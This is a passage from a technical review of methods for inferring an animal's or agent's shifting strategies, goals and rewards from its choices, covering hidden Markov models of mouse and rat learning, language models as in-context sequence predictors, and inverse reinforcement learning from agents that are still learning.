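They settled on four states. In two of them the mouse followed the patch, with a slight preference for one side. In the other two it was disengaged and mostly picked one side. Mice still did fairly well when disengaged, because they tended to prefer the side where the patch was appearing more often. A mouse was more likely to become disengaged if it had recently received more reward, perhaps because it was no longer thirsty.

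The observer has to choose the number of states. A model with more states can always fit the recorded choices at least as well, so researchers leave out some sessions, fit the model to the rest, and calculate how probable the left-out choices are under the model. Mohammadi and colleagues found that four states came close to the best score, and preferred four to five because four was simpler and easier to interpret. This is sensible, but it makes the number of states partly a decision about presentation. A good score also doesn't rule out that the choices came from a different set of states, which is the problem of identifiability.

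A GLM-HMM can make gradual learning look like sudden changes of strategy, because each of its states has constant weights. Suppose a mouse's contrast weight rises steadily from 0 to 4 over 20 sessions, which takes its accuracy on easy trials from 50 to 98 percent. The model can only approximate this rise in steps, for example with states at 0.7, 2 and 3.3, so an observer would report two sudden changes when there were none. Testing on left-out sessions won't remove the extra states, because they improve prediction on those sessions too.

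PsyTrack makes the opposite error. When Roy and colleagues simulated weights that jumped between sessions and fit the model without a separate step size for changes between sessions, PsyTrack estimated gradual changes instead of jumps.

### Drift and switching in one model

*Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* (Bruijns, Lau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Each state has its own weights, as in the GLM-HMM, but the weights can drift, as in PsyTrack. They change only between sessions. A single state can therefore cover a slow improvement, and the model can start a new state when behavior changes abruptly.

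The model is called infinite because the observer does not set the number of states. Whenever the mouse switches states, it has some probability of entering one it has never used before, and otherwise it is more likely to return to states it uses often. In practice, the researchers set a limit of 15 states, and no mouse used more than 12.

It is also a *semi-Markov* model, which means that each state has its own distribution of lengths of stay. In an ordinary HMM, the chance of leaving a state is the same on every trial, so the most common length of stay is one trial. The researchers excluded distributions that would favor very short stays, because otherwise the states might have followed the random sequence of left and right patches instead of the mouse's strategy.

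The data came from 134 mice, which averaged 24.4 sessions and about 14,800 trials each. The researchers fitted the model to each mouse's data separately, using the left and right contrasts, a running average of past choices and a side preference as inputs.

They also tested the model without drift. The average number of states that covered more than 2 percent of a mouse's trials rose from 5.2 to 9.1, as expected from the staircase argument, but predictions became only somewhat worse. Extra states can largely substitute for drift, so predictive accuracy is weak evidence of whether a mouse changed gradually or in steps.

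### Three stages and returning strategies

Bruijns and colleagues sorted the states into types by the share of easy trials on which a mouse in that state would earn a reward, and used these types to divide each mouse's training into three stages. The last column gives the average share of sessions in each stage for mice with shorter and longer training.

| Stage | Reward rate on easy trials | Typical behavior | Share of sessions |
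|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 60% | Ignores the patch, often prefers one side | 24% / 21% |
| 2 | 60–78% | Responds to patches on one side, guesses on the other | 17% / 14% |
| 3 | Above 78% | Responds to patches on both sides | 59% / 65% |

Most mice passed through all three stages. Their order is partly a matter of definition, because a mouse's stage is the highest type of state that it has so far used for most of a session, so the stage can never fall even though the states themselves sometimes got worse. The researchers chose the boundaries by inspection and admit that the one between stages 2 and 3 is less clear. The one-sided behavior in stage 2 is stronger evidence of a real intermediate step. Of the stage 2 states, 86 percent were one-sided, although a mouse could also earn an intermediate reward rate by being moderately accurate on both sides.

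A mouse's side preference in stage 1 did not predict its preference in stage 2. Of 56 mice that entered stage 2 suddenly, 31 had shown the same preference in stage 1 and 25 had not, about what chance would produce. On average, side preferences stayed nearly constant within a state and changed mainly when a new state appeared. Sensitivity to contrast improved both within states and when new states appeared.

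Most new states first appeared at the start of a session. The model may exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because it draws a new starting state for every session, while a mid-session switch requires an additional transition. But earlier work with other methods also found changes at session boundaries.

Old strategies often came back. The model needed eight states to describe one mouse, and several of them disappeared for a while and returned in a later session. In its twelfth session, the mouse suddenly turned the wheel to the right for about 50 trials, even when the patch was on the left, and then went back to responding accurately. The model assigned those trials to a separate state. PsyTrack would show the weights moving away and back, but it can't label two separate periods as the same strategy.

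The model also used different states before and after this lapse, although overall accuracy was about the same. The mouse made more errors on left patches before the lapse and more on right patches afterward. The difference was significant (p < 0.0006), but the test used the same choices that had defined the two states, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

### The drift variance that had to be set by hand

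Whether the model counts a change in behavior as drift or as a new strategy depends on how far it lets a state's weights move between sessions. Bruijns and colleagues could not reliably estimate the variance of these movements together with the model's other parameters. They compared values from 0.01 to 0.24 on held-out trials and used 0.04 for every mouse. With this value, a weight typically moves by 0.2 from one session to the next, or by about 1 over the average mouse's training. They describe the setting as critical and note that the right value may differ between mice or change during training.

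The data give limited guidance on this choice because many combinations of settings predicted the hidden trials about equally well. The researchers concentrated on small variances because they wanted each state to keep a consistent identity. The number of strategies inferred for a mouse therefore probably depends partly on their preference about what counts as one strategy.

In tests on simulated mice, the procedure correctly recovered between two and nine states. When a simulated mouse improved gradually within a single state, the fit also used one state, but the variance assumed in the fit (0.03) was almost the same as that of the simulated changes (0.031). The fit might still use extra states for a mouse that learned much faster than the assumed variance implies.

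The model also has trouble with gradual changes within a session. Mice tend to get worse toward the end of a session, often too gradually for the model to switch to a new state, and the weights can drift only between sessions. Mice simulated from the fitted models were somewhat more accurate than the real ones.

### States that mix several learners

The inputs so far have been things the observer can see, such as contrasts and past choices. The *mixture-of-agents HMM* adds hidden value estimates by running several simple learners, called agents, on the same record of choices and rewards. Each learner A has its own estimate Q_A(y) of how good option y is. In hidden state z, the probability of choosing y is proportional to

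exp(Σ_A β_z,A Q_A(y))

where β_z,A is the weight of learner A in that state. All the estimates keep updating whatever the state is. A switch changes only how much each learner counts.

Researchers applied the model to 20 rats in a two-step task. The rat first chose between two ports. Each usually led to a different reward port, but 20 percent of the time it led to the other one. One reward port paid out much more often than the other, and the better port changed without warning. When a rat takes the rare route and finds a reward, a learner that knows the routes should favor the other first choice next time, because that choice usually leads to the rewarded port. A learner that ignores the routes will favor the choice it just made. The model included both kinds of learner, two forms of habit and a side preference.

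With three states, the rats usually began a session in a state in which they avoided recently visited reward ports, which looks like exploration, and then moved to one in which knowledge of the routes had the most influence. By the end of the session, this influence had usually dropped and the rats repeated themselves more. The learner that ignored the routes had little weight in any state, so there was no sign of a shift from planning to simple reward learning. Adding a fourth state slightly improved predictions of left-out sessions, but the researchers kept three to make the rats easier to compare.

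They also checked the states against the rats' pauses between trials, which they had not used to fit the model. The states explained about 2 percent of the variation in pauses beyond what reward and time in the session explained. This effect is small, but it is useful evidence that the states are more than a convenient summary of choices. The model still depends on its list of learners, each with a constant learning rate. If the right learner is missing, switches between the others may compensate for it, much as a drifting learning rate can compensate when a model leaves out forgetting.

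### What a live observer would lose

These results come mainly from offline fits to complete records. PsyTrack finds the whole path of the weights at once, and its step sizes also depend on every trial. Bruijns and colleagues drew 48,000 random samples of the complete explanation from each of 16 starting points per mouse, then picked out the most common kinds of solution by hand. The states shown for the 20 rats depend on both earlier and later choices.

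Estimating an animal's strategy from later trials as well as earlier ones can falsely suggest that the animal anticipated a change. In the phase of the mouse task where the patch appeared more often on one side for a block of trials, a trained mouse seemed to shift its preference shortly before a long block ended. Roy and colleagues explain that this early shift is largely an artifact of smoothing, which spreads each change over the trials on both sides of it.

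The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose a mouse that guesses evenly develops a small, sudden preference for the right, and the step size σ for the side weight is 0.03. On average, the estimates will have covered this much of the jump:

| Trials since the jump | Live filter | Smoother |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0% | 24% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 53% | 76% |
| 200 | 95% | 98% |

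The live filter's estimate never moves early, but it takes about 45 trials to get halfway to the new value. The estimate is also less certain. In this example, the standard error of the side weight is about 0.24 for the filter and about 0.17 for the smoother. A live version of PsyTrack could use the Gaussian approximation from the maze model, but the observer would have to take the step sizes from earlier sessions or other animals.

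The GLM-HMM is easier to run in real time. Once an observer has fitted the weights and transition probabilities to earlier sessions, the forward recursion gives the probability of each state after every choice. As in the example with an old and a new policy, a few informative choices can be enough to detect a switch, but the observer can only detect switches to states found in the earlier sessions.

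A live version of the infinite model would have to recognize new strategies as they appear. After a few surprising choices, the mouse could be in a new state, back in an old one, or making mistakes. An offline fit can use the next hundred trials to tell which. A particle filter could track all three possibilities, with each particle carrying its own list of states. However, a state's weights don't change while the mouse isn't using it, so repeated resampling would gradually eliminate the differences between particles in those weights, as it does with a constant learning rate.

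Tests of prediction also differ in their relevance to live tracking. Bruijns and colleagues hid a random 10 percent of the trials in each session, so the model could use choices from before and after each gap, which is easier than predicting the next choice. Mohammadi and colleagues left out whole sessions and scored them with the forward recursion, which amounts to predicting each choice from the earlier ones in that session. Their scores are therefore a better guide to how well a live observer would predict choices.

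Bruijns and colleagues also mention an existing method that works trial by trial. It starts with a list of simple strategies, checks how well each one matches the agent's choices, and gives evidence exponentially less weight as it ages. It can follow strategies as they come and go, but only those on the list.

### Language models as observers

A language model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, so it could track an agent as it acts without anyone fitting a model to that agent. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with open-weight Qwen and Llama models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. They generated sequences from 234 HMM settings, put the symbols into the prompt, and asked for the next one, so any learning happened in context.

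With enough context, the language models' predictions were often about as accurate as those of an algorithm given the true transition and output probabilities. They usually improved faster and more reliably than predictions from Baum–Welch, the standard procedure for fitting an HMM. The models' probability distributions also approached the correct ones, so the models did more than predict the most common symbol.

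Convergence was slower, and sometimes failed, when the sequences were very random or the hidden state changed rarely. In the slowest settings, a two-state agent would have a 0.5 percent chance of switching on each trial, so each strategy would last 200 trials on average. Rare changes matter for tracking strategies because animals can easily keep a strategy that long.

Dai and colleagues also tested the language model on two animal datasets. The first came from seven mice in the patch task. With more than 1,000 earlier trials in the prompt, the model predicted 86.2 percent of their choices correctly, compared with an average of 82.2 percent for the 2022 GLM-HMM. The second came from rats that had to keep learning which of two options was more rewarding, with no picture to guide them. Here longer prompts helped only slightly, and the language model did much worse than a specialized model. This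 is a serious limitation for an observer who wants to track learning, and the researchers attribute it to the more complex and less stable behavior of animals that are still learning.

In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how 12 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters make these predictions. The models' predictions again approached the optimum as the context grew, but the researchers conclude that the models don't carry out the optimal step-by-step update. The models seem to learn a rule for predicting the next symbol from a limited window of recent ones, even when older symbols would help. Larger models may behave differently.

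This approach predicts the agent's next action but doesn't give an observer a labeled state, learning rate or transition probability. Some of that information may be present in the language model's activations. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear readout could recover the correct probabilities of the hidden states. Changing the corresponding activations in the later layers changed the predictions as expected, so the model was using this information. In the earliest layers, the readout sometimes worked just as well, but changing the activations had no such effect. The same was true in every layer of another model, OLMo-2-1B.

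The researchers needed the correct state probabilities to train the readout, and they could calculate them because they had generated the sequences themselves. For a real animal, those probabilities are unknown. An observer could instead train the readout on simulated agents, as Pan and colleagues did with LaseNet, but would again have to simulate the right kind of agent.

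## Inferring goals and rewards from an agent that is still learning

An observer may want to know an agent's goals as well as its strategy for responding. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward an agent pursues from its behavior. The standard methods assume that the agent is an expert who nearly always chooses the best actions for its reward. An agent that is still learning, or that plans badly, makes mistakes, and these methods treat the mistakes as preferences. For example, a chess beginner who keeps losing the queen would appear to want to lose it.

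### Goals and failed plans

The problem is easiest when the goal is one item on a short list. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, track agents that plan only part of the way ahead. In one of their test problems, an agent walks through a maze with locked doors to get one of three gems. Each key works only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, although it needed to collect two other keys, and it can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes perfect planning would then rule out the blue gem, since a perfect planner seeking it would never waste the key.

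Their algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), assumes that the agent works as follows:

1. It has one goal, fixed from the start.
2. When it has no plan for its present situation, it searches for one. It examines a random number of possible situations, then plans a route to a promising one.
3. Otherwise it carries out the plan it has.

The agent plans with a noisy search, examining situation s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), where f is the estimated total cost of reaching goal g through s, and γ sets how random the search is. It then carries out its plans without error.

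SIPS is a particle filter for this model. Each particle holds a goal, a partial plan and the position the plan has led to. When the agent moves, the filter extends any plan that has run out and reweights each particle by how well its position matches the observed one. Suppose 30 percent of simulated agents that want the blue gem waste the key on the first door, compared with 2 percent of those that want the red gem. If the real agent opens that door, the odds of blue against red rise by a factor of 15, even though the agent's plan is bound to fail. The filter doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance, because it plans only as far ahead as its simulated agents do.

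In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs, six of them with poor or failed plans, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. The SIPS estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average judgments. The correlation was 0.51 for a Bayesian form of IRL, which computes a full policy for each goal and treats mistakes as random slips. In a run where the agent turned back for a key it had passed, the IRL method continued to favor the wrong gem because it gives a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its last moves.

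Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy separately from agreement with people. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of a run. The last column shows results for a version of IRL that was given in advance the situations the agent would visit.

| Problem | SIPS | Ordinary IRL | IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
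| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Network intrusion (20 goals) | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

In two of these problems, ordinary IRL did no better than guessing because its calculation of the best policies had not converged, so SIPS's lead there mainly shows that it needs less computation. Comparing SIPS with the version that has advance knowledge is a better test of the two models of the agent, although no live observer could use that version. SIPS was more accurate early on in three of the four problems, but the version with advance knowledge was more accurate in all four by the end. In the maze, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 7 seconds for that version and 154 for ordinary IRL.

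The badly planned runs in these tests came from the same planning model and settings that SIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried simulated planners that gave up sooner, and accuracy three quarters of the way through a maze run fell from 73 to 53 percent. With five people, who completed 30 runs each, SIPS was right 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in the spelling problem. These results are encouraging because nobody knows how those people planned.

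### When the goal itself can change

SIPS can bring back a goal that it has discarded. It proposes a goal close to the agent's present position and simulates a history in which the agent had this goal all along. This corrects an observer's mistake, but it can't represent an agent that changes its goal.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes a different restriction, the short list of goals, by extending SIPS to propose new goals after every action. If someone puts the letter block "i" on top of "n" and "k", the word "pink" comes to mind. If they then put a "t" on top of the "p", they would have to undo that move to spell "pink", so the planning model lowers the probability of that word. The list of candidate goals grows, but the person in this example still has one goal throughout.

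*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to a single destination, may have changed her mind, or may have finished one errand and started the next. The paper's models of how people interpret such movements include one in which the goal can change over time and one in which an agent visits a subgoal on the way to its goal.

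To track a goal that can change, the observer needs a transition model for it, p(gₜ₊₁ | gₜ). If the model allows even a small chance of a switch, the observer can recognize a change after a few steps, as in the example with an old and a new policy. An observer of a language-model agent whose goal may drift also needs a transition model.

A higher switching probability makes the observer faster to notice a change of goal but more likely to mistake a detour for one. With two possible goals and a switching probability of 50 percent, both goals are equally likely before every step, so the observer's inference depends only on the latest movement. Baker and colleagues treat a simple rule based on motion cues as this kind of limiting case.

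A constant switching probability is also crude, because animals and people usually change goals for a reason. Several methods give the agent a small set of rewards, often called intentions, and differ in how it moves among them:

- *Dynamic IRL* makes the reward a mixture of a few maps of how attractive each place is, and lets the mixture change smoothly.
- *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) has the agent jump between separate intentions, with probabilities that depend only on the present one.
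- *SWIRL* lets these probabilities depend on where the agent is, and adds a short window of history. The window has to be short, because two steps of history in a maze with 127 positions already make 16,129 combinations.
- *PRISM* replaces the window with a recurrent network that summarizes the whole history.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduced PRISM and first tested it on a simulated agent that gets frustrated. The agent heads for one corner of a grid and, after hitting c barriers, gives up with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. PRISM predicted the agent's actions best. The second method on the list came close even though the simulation violates that method's central assumption, so a good predictive score is weak evidence about what makes an agent switch. However, that method recovered the reward for the giving-up phase less accurately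 than PRISM did.

PRISM was then tested on recordings of ten thirsty mice, which explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours and could drink at most once every 90 seconds. When set to use three intentions, PRISM found one that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance and one that looks like exploration. SWIRL had found similar ones. PRISM's log likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM typically assigned a probability of 0.52 to the mouse's actual next move, and SWIRL 0.48. The comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage, because its network uses the mouse's current action to assign an intention. If the test scores use these assignments, PRISM's prediction of each action is based partly on that action.

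PRISM learns its reward maps offline from complete records. After training, its default network could probably label new steps as they come in, because it processes the record in order.

### Recovering a reward from learning steps

A list of goals doesn't show how much an agent wants each one, which matters for an agent such as a bandit player who likes both the money and the tune that one machine plays. A learner can reveal more about these preferences than an expert because the learner also shows which mistakes they stop making, while an expert driver, for example, shows only the fast line around a circuit.

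Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ:

R(s, a) = ω₁φ₁(s, a) + … + ω_qφ_q(s, a)

The observer wants the weights ω. The learner has a policy with parameters θ and changes them in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Let M be the matrix that gives how fast the expected total of each feature grows with each policy parameter. Since the reward is linear in the features, the gradient of the expected reward is M times ω, and one learning step is

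θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜMₜω

If the observer knows the parameters, the learning rates αₜ and the matrices Mₜ, only ω is unknown. Writing Δₜ for the step on the left, least squares gives

ω̂ = (Σₜ αₜ² MₜᵀMₜ)⁻¹ Σₜ αₜMₜᵀΔₜ

Suppose the features are money and music, and the policy has two parameters. Raising the first brings the player money at a rate of 2 and music at a rate of 1. Raising the second brings only music, at a rate of 1. In a single learning step with α = 0.1, the two parameters move by 0.5 and 0.1, which is enough to find the weights of both features. The second movement gives 0.1 × ω_music = 0.1, so music has a weight of 1. The first gives 0.1 × (2ω_money + 1) = 0.5, so money has a weight of 2.

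Ramponi and colleagues assume how the agent learns and work out what it finds rewarding. Ashwood and colleagues did the reverse in their work on mice, where they knew what the experiment rewarded and tried to find out how the mice learned from it.

The calculation works only if the observer lists the right features and no feature's column in M is a combination of the others. If money and music always rise together, the observer can recover only their combined weight. The true reward must also stay the same over the steps used, and the agent must still be improving, because at its optimum the gradient is zero and its parameters stop moving.

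In practice, the observer must also estimate M from recordings of the agent's behavior. Ramponi and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error in ω. One part of the bound shrinks as the observer watches more learning steps, but another part shrinks only with more recordings of each policy. In their simulations, the second part made no visible difference.

### What is lost when only behavior is visible

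The developer of an artificial agent can see its policy parameters, but an outside observer usually sees only states and actions. Ramponi and colleagues handle this case with a method called LOGEL. For each stage of learning, LOGEL finds the policy parameters that make the recorded actions most probable, which is called *behavioral cloning*. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the reward weights until both converge.

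The observer cannot recover the overall size of the reward because the learning rate and the weights appear only as a product, so doubling every α and halving every weight predicts exactly the same steps. The observer can still recover the relative weights, such as money counting twice as much as music.

The steps also become much harder to measure, because each one is now the difference between two noisy estimates. If an agent chooses about evenly between two options and then shifts its log odds by 0.1, an observer needs about 3,200 choices before the step and 3,200 after it to measure the shift with a standard error of 0.05. This is feasible for an artificial agent that collects a large batch of experience between updates, if the observer knows when the updates happen. But the bandit player updates after every choice, so the observer sees only one choice from each policy.

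LOGEL nevertheless worked in simulation. In a small grid with five regions, it recovered the reward weights of four kinds of learner, including some that do not follow a gradient. An earlier method, which assumes that each update improves the policy, failed for one of them and needed more learning steps for two others. The researchers also tried LOGEL on two simulated robots, using learning steps 10 to 20 because the first ones were too noisy. New agents trained on the recovered rewards learned to score well on the original reward, although more slowly on one of the robots. The earlier method failed on the hopping robot, but it also had a harder task. It had to learn the whole reward as a neural network, while LOGEL only had to learn the weights of two hand-picked features, distance moved and effort.

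Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, drop the need for hand-picked features and represent the reward with a neural network. To get enough data per policy, they pool neighboring episodes and clone one policy from each pool, or "bundle". A large bundle has more data but mixes policies that differ more. Their bound on the squared error of a cloned policy is

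4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where B is the number of episodes in a bundle, T is the length of an episode, ε is the largest change in the policy from one episode to the next, and γ here is the discount on later rewards. |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and δ controls the confidence level. The middle term falls as the bundle grows, while the other two rise.

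The experiment used a grid of 49 squares, 5,000 episodes and bundles of 15. A new policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original agent. The first 750 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward, which suggests that an observer need not wait until learning ends. Estimates varied most for squares the agent rarely visited. The method also worked even when some of the agent's design was unknown, but when the clone had 32 hidden units instead of the agent's 16, the new policy earned only 46.9.

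The theory does not explain this success. A squared error of this kind can never exceed 1, but with the experiment's γ = 0.999, the first term of the bound exceeds 1 unless ε is below about 0.00002, so the bound is uninformative for larger ε. With ε that small, the agent's probabilities could shift by at most nine percentage points over all 5,000 episodes, which is almost certainly less than it needed to learn the task. The method also assumes more about the learner than LOGEL does. The observer has to know the update rule and the learning rate, which has to be small.

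### Inverse contextual bandits: what the agent believed its reward to be

These methods infer the reward that the agent is learning to pursue, and use its behavior during learning only as evidence of that reward. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) also aims to infer what the agent believed at each point during learning. Its main example is the allocation of donated livers. Doctors learn over the years which patients benefit most, and the record shows whom they chose but not what they concluded from the results.

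In their model, the agent sees a list of features xₜ[a] for each possible action a, such as each patient on a waiting list. The average reward for that action is ρ · x[a]. The agent doesn't know the weights ρ and holds a Gaussian belief about them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. At each decision it draws one set of weights from this belief and makes a softmax choice based on them. It then observes a reward r and updates its belief:

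Σₜ₊₁ = (Σₜ⁻¹ + xxᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

μₜ₊₁ = Σₜ₊₁(Σₜ⁻¹μₜ + rₜx/σ²)

Here x is the features of the chosen action and σ² is the variance of the reward r. The observer sees the features and the choices but never r. As in the linear inverse filter, the agent's uncertainty Σ does not depend on the hidden evidence, so the observer can calculate it from a guess at its initial value. The mean depends on r, so the algorithm draws many sequences of rewards that fit the recorded choices, each of which gives a sequence of beliefs. It uses these sequences to improve its estimates of the true weights and the initial belief, then repeats the process.

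A second version assumes no learning rule. Instead, the center of the agent's belief takes a small random step between decisions, much like the weights in PsyTrack. Both versions use the complete record, so they are smoothers.

### Liver transplants, 1995 to 2020

Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to US records of patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. It estimated the relative importance of eight features, including creatinine, bilirubin and INR, a measure of blood clotting. These three laboratory values make up the MELD score, which rates the severity of liver disease.

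In 2000, INR and creatinine were the least important features. Their importance rose a lot after the MELD score came into use in 2002, then fell somewhat toward the end of the decade, when more patients received priority through exceptions to the score. It rose again from 2015, the year such exceptions were officially capped. The algorithm had no information about these events.

The match is impressive but not perfect, because bilirubin, which is also part of the score, did not gain importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin counts for less in the score and may have mattered more once patients were sicker. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

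It is also unclear whether the method tracked anyone's beliefs. An official rule that ranks patients by their MELD score changes who receives each liver even if no doctor changes their mind. The choices would look the same as if doctors had changed their minds, so the estimated "belief" would move in either case. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, stating that the method only describes how an agent is effectively behaving and does not identify its real intentions.

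Simulated learners allow a more direct test, because their beliefs are known. The researchers took the features of real patients and organs and let simulated agents choose among them. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights, added up over all eight features, for five of the seven agents:

| Simulated agent | IRL that assumes no change | Version with Bayesian updates | Version without a learning rule |
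|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Updates by Bayes' rule | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Jumps to the true weights | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Improves steadily | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Improves, then gets worse | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

As expected, the Bayesian version did best when the agent followed Bayes' rule, and the more flexible version did best when it did not. The agent in the first row never changes, which is exactly what ordinary IRL assumes, yet ordinary IRL's error was twice that of the Bayesian version and varied greatly over the five runs. Some of the new methods' advantage may therefore come from more stable estimation rather than from tracking changes in the agent. The advantage over ordinary IRL was small for the agents in the last two rows, whose weights did change gradually.

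Two simpler ways of allowing for change did worse. Dividing the record into five or ten periods and running ordinary IRL on each gave larger errors than assuming no change, because each period had too little data. The other method assumes that later choices earn more than earlier ones, since the agent is improving. This assumption can fail, because a doctor who is improving may still see worse outcomes if sicker patients arrive. The method's estimates of the true reward were about three times as far off as those from weighting all features equally.

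### What an observer can guarantee

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask which of these inferences have guarantees. Their observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards, and outputs an estimate Rₜ of the true reward R* at every step. A method succeeds if its total error over T steps grows more slowly than T (*sublinear* growth), because the average error per step then approaches zero.

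The answer depends on the learner. A *no-regret* learner earns nearly as much as the best action would have. With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

T · maxₐ R*(a) − Σₜ R*(aₜ) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T goes to zero

For this learner, the observer can identify good behavior with a simple strategy. At each step, the observer announces a reward of 1 for the learner's previous action and 0 for every other action. Anyone who maximized that reward would copy the learner one step late. They would lose at most 1 on the first step, when there is nothing to copy, and on each later step exactly what the learner lost on the step before. If the learner loses at most f(T) over T steps, they lose at most 1 + f(T). When f(T) is √T, that is at most 101 over 10,000 steps, or about 0.01 per step.

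When the environment has several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the paper gives a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The bound relies on the same argument, which does not seem sufficient here. Suppose a coin flip sends the learner to one of two rooms for the rest of the episode, and each room has one good action and one bad one. The observer sees what the learner does in that room and learns nothing about the other. But the paper's error measure replays the episode from the beginning, so half of the replays go to the other room, where a wrong guess adds to the observer's error at every step. The bound probably needs an extra condition, such as requiring the learner to visit every state that a replay could reach.

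Recovering the reward is impossible in general. A learner that always plays the first of two actions has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and also if both are 0.5. The distance between these two reward functions is about 0.71, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 1,000 steps, the total error in one of the two cases is at least 350, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The same example shows that recovery is also impossible when error is measured by the largest error in any action's reward, or by the difference between the softmax policies that the true and estimated rewards imply.

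This is the familiar ambiguity of IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many rewards can yield the same behavior. The no-regret condition does not exclude this ambiguity, because a learner may get everything right from the start. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every no-regret learner, but a particular learner may reveal more. For example, if a learner tries an option less often the worse that option looks, its choices would give the observer some information about how bad the option is.

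### Averaging the choices of a softmax learner

The second kind of learner makes softmax choices (*Boltzmann* choices in the paper) using its own estimate of the rewards. The estimate converges to the true rewards, in the sense that its total error over T steps is at most some f(T) that again grows more slowly than T. The inverse temperature β stays fixed, so the learner never stops trying the worse options.

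The observer can then work backward from how often the learner has chosen each action. If pₜ(a) is the share of past choices that went to action a, the estimate is

Rₜ(a) = (1/β)(log pₜ(a) − average of log pₜ over all actions) + constant

Suppose two options are worth 0.8 and 0.2 and β is 5. The learner will eventually choose the worse option about 4.7 percent of the time. If it has done so in 47 of 1,000 choices, the estimated difference in reward is log(953/47)/5, or 0.60, which matches the true difference.

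The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the chance difference between the recorded shares and the learner's average policy, which shrinks as choices accumulate. The second is the difference between the average policy and the final one, which arises because the learner started with wrong estimates. The learner's total error is limited, so the average over a long record is close to the final policy. If f(T) is proportional to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than √T.

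The observer has to know β and also the sum of the rewards over all actions, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards. The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every action, and it is weak for actions the learner rarely chooses. In the example, the part of the bound due to chance is still about 1.3 after 1,000 choices, at 95 percent confidence, which is twice the difference between the two options. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take roughly 240,000 choices. The method does far better than its guarantee here, since chance typically shifts the estimated difference by only about 0.03 after 1,000 choices.

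But averaging is a poor way to detect change. If the two options swapped values after 1,000 choices, the observer would need about 1,000 more before the options even looked equal. The theorems and LOGEL exclude this case by assuming a constant reward. PRISM lets the reward change, but it assumes that the agent already acts almost optimally for its current intention. Neither set of assumptions covers an agent that changes its goal while still learning how to achieve it.

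For a softmax learner with a set A of actions and no changing states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total difference between the true and estimated softmax policies to the order of β√(|A|T). With several states, they conjecture a bound of the order of β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The averaging result already implies that this total difference grows sublinearly once the learner has tried every action, because similar rewards produce similar softmax policies. The conjectured bounds would be stronger because they do not get worse when the learner rarely chooses some action. Whether the results also hold for random rewards, such as the slot machine payoffs in the bandit task, is still an open question.

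## What behavior cannot reveal

A longer record would correct some of the errors described so far, but not all. Two hidden states, or two settings of a model, are *exactly non-identifiable* if they give the same probability to every record the observer could collect. They are *weakly identifiable* if those probabilities differ, but by too little for the observer to tell the two apart using the available record.

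More data help an observer choose between two explanations only when identifiability is weak rather than absent. The observed choices change the odds between the explanations only through the ratio of the probabilities that the two explanations assign to those choices. If that ratio is always 1, even a million choices leave the odds unchanged.

### Two learners who start out alike

Suppose two players value both slot machines at 0 and every reward is worth 1. The first has a learning rate α of 0.05 and an inverse temperature β of 4, and the second has α = 0.2 and β = 1. After one reward from the right-hand machine, its value is 0.05 for the first player and 0.2 for the second. Multiplied by β, both values come to 0.2, so both players choose that machine next with probability 0.55. More rewards in a row from the same machine separate them:

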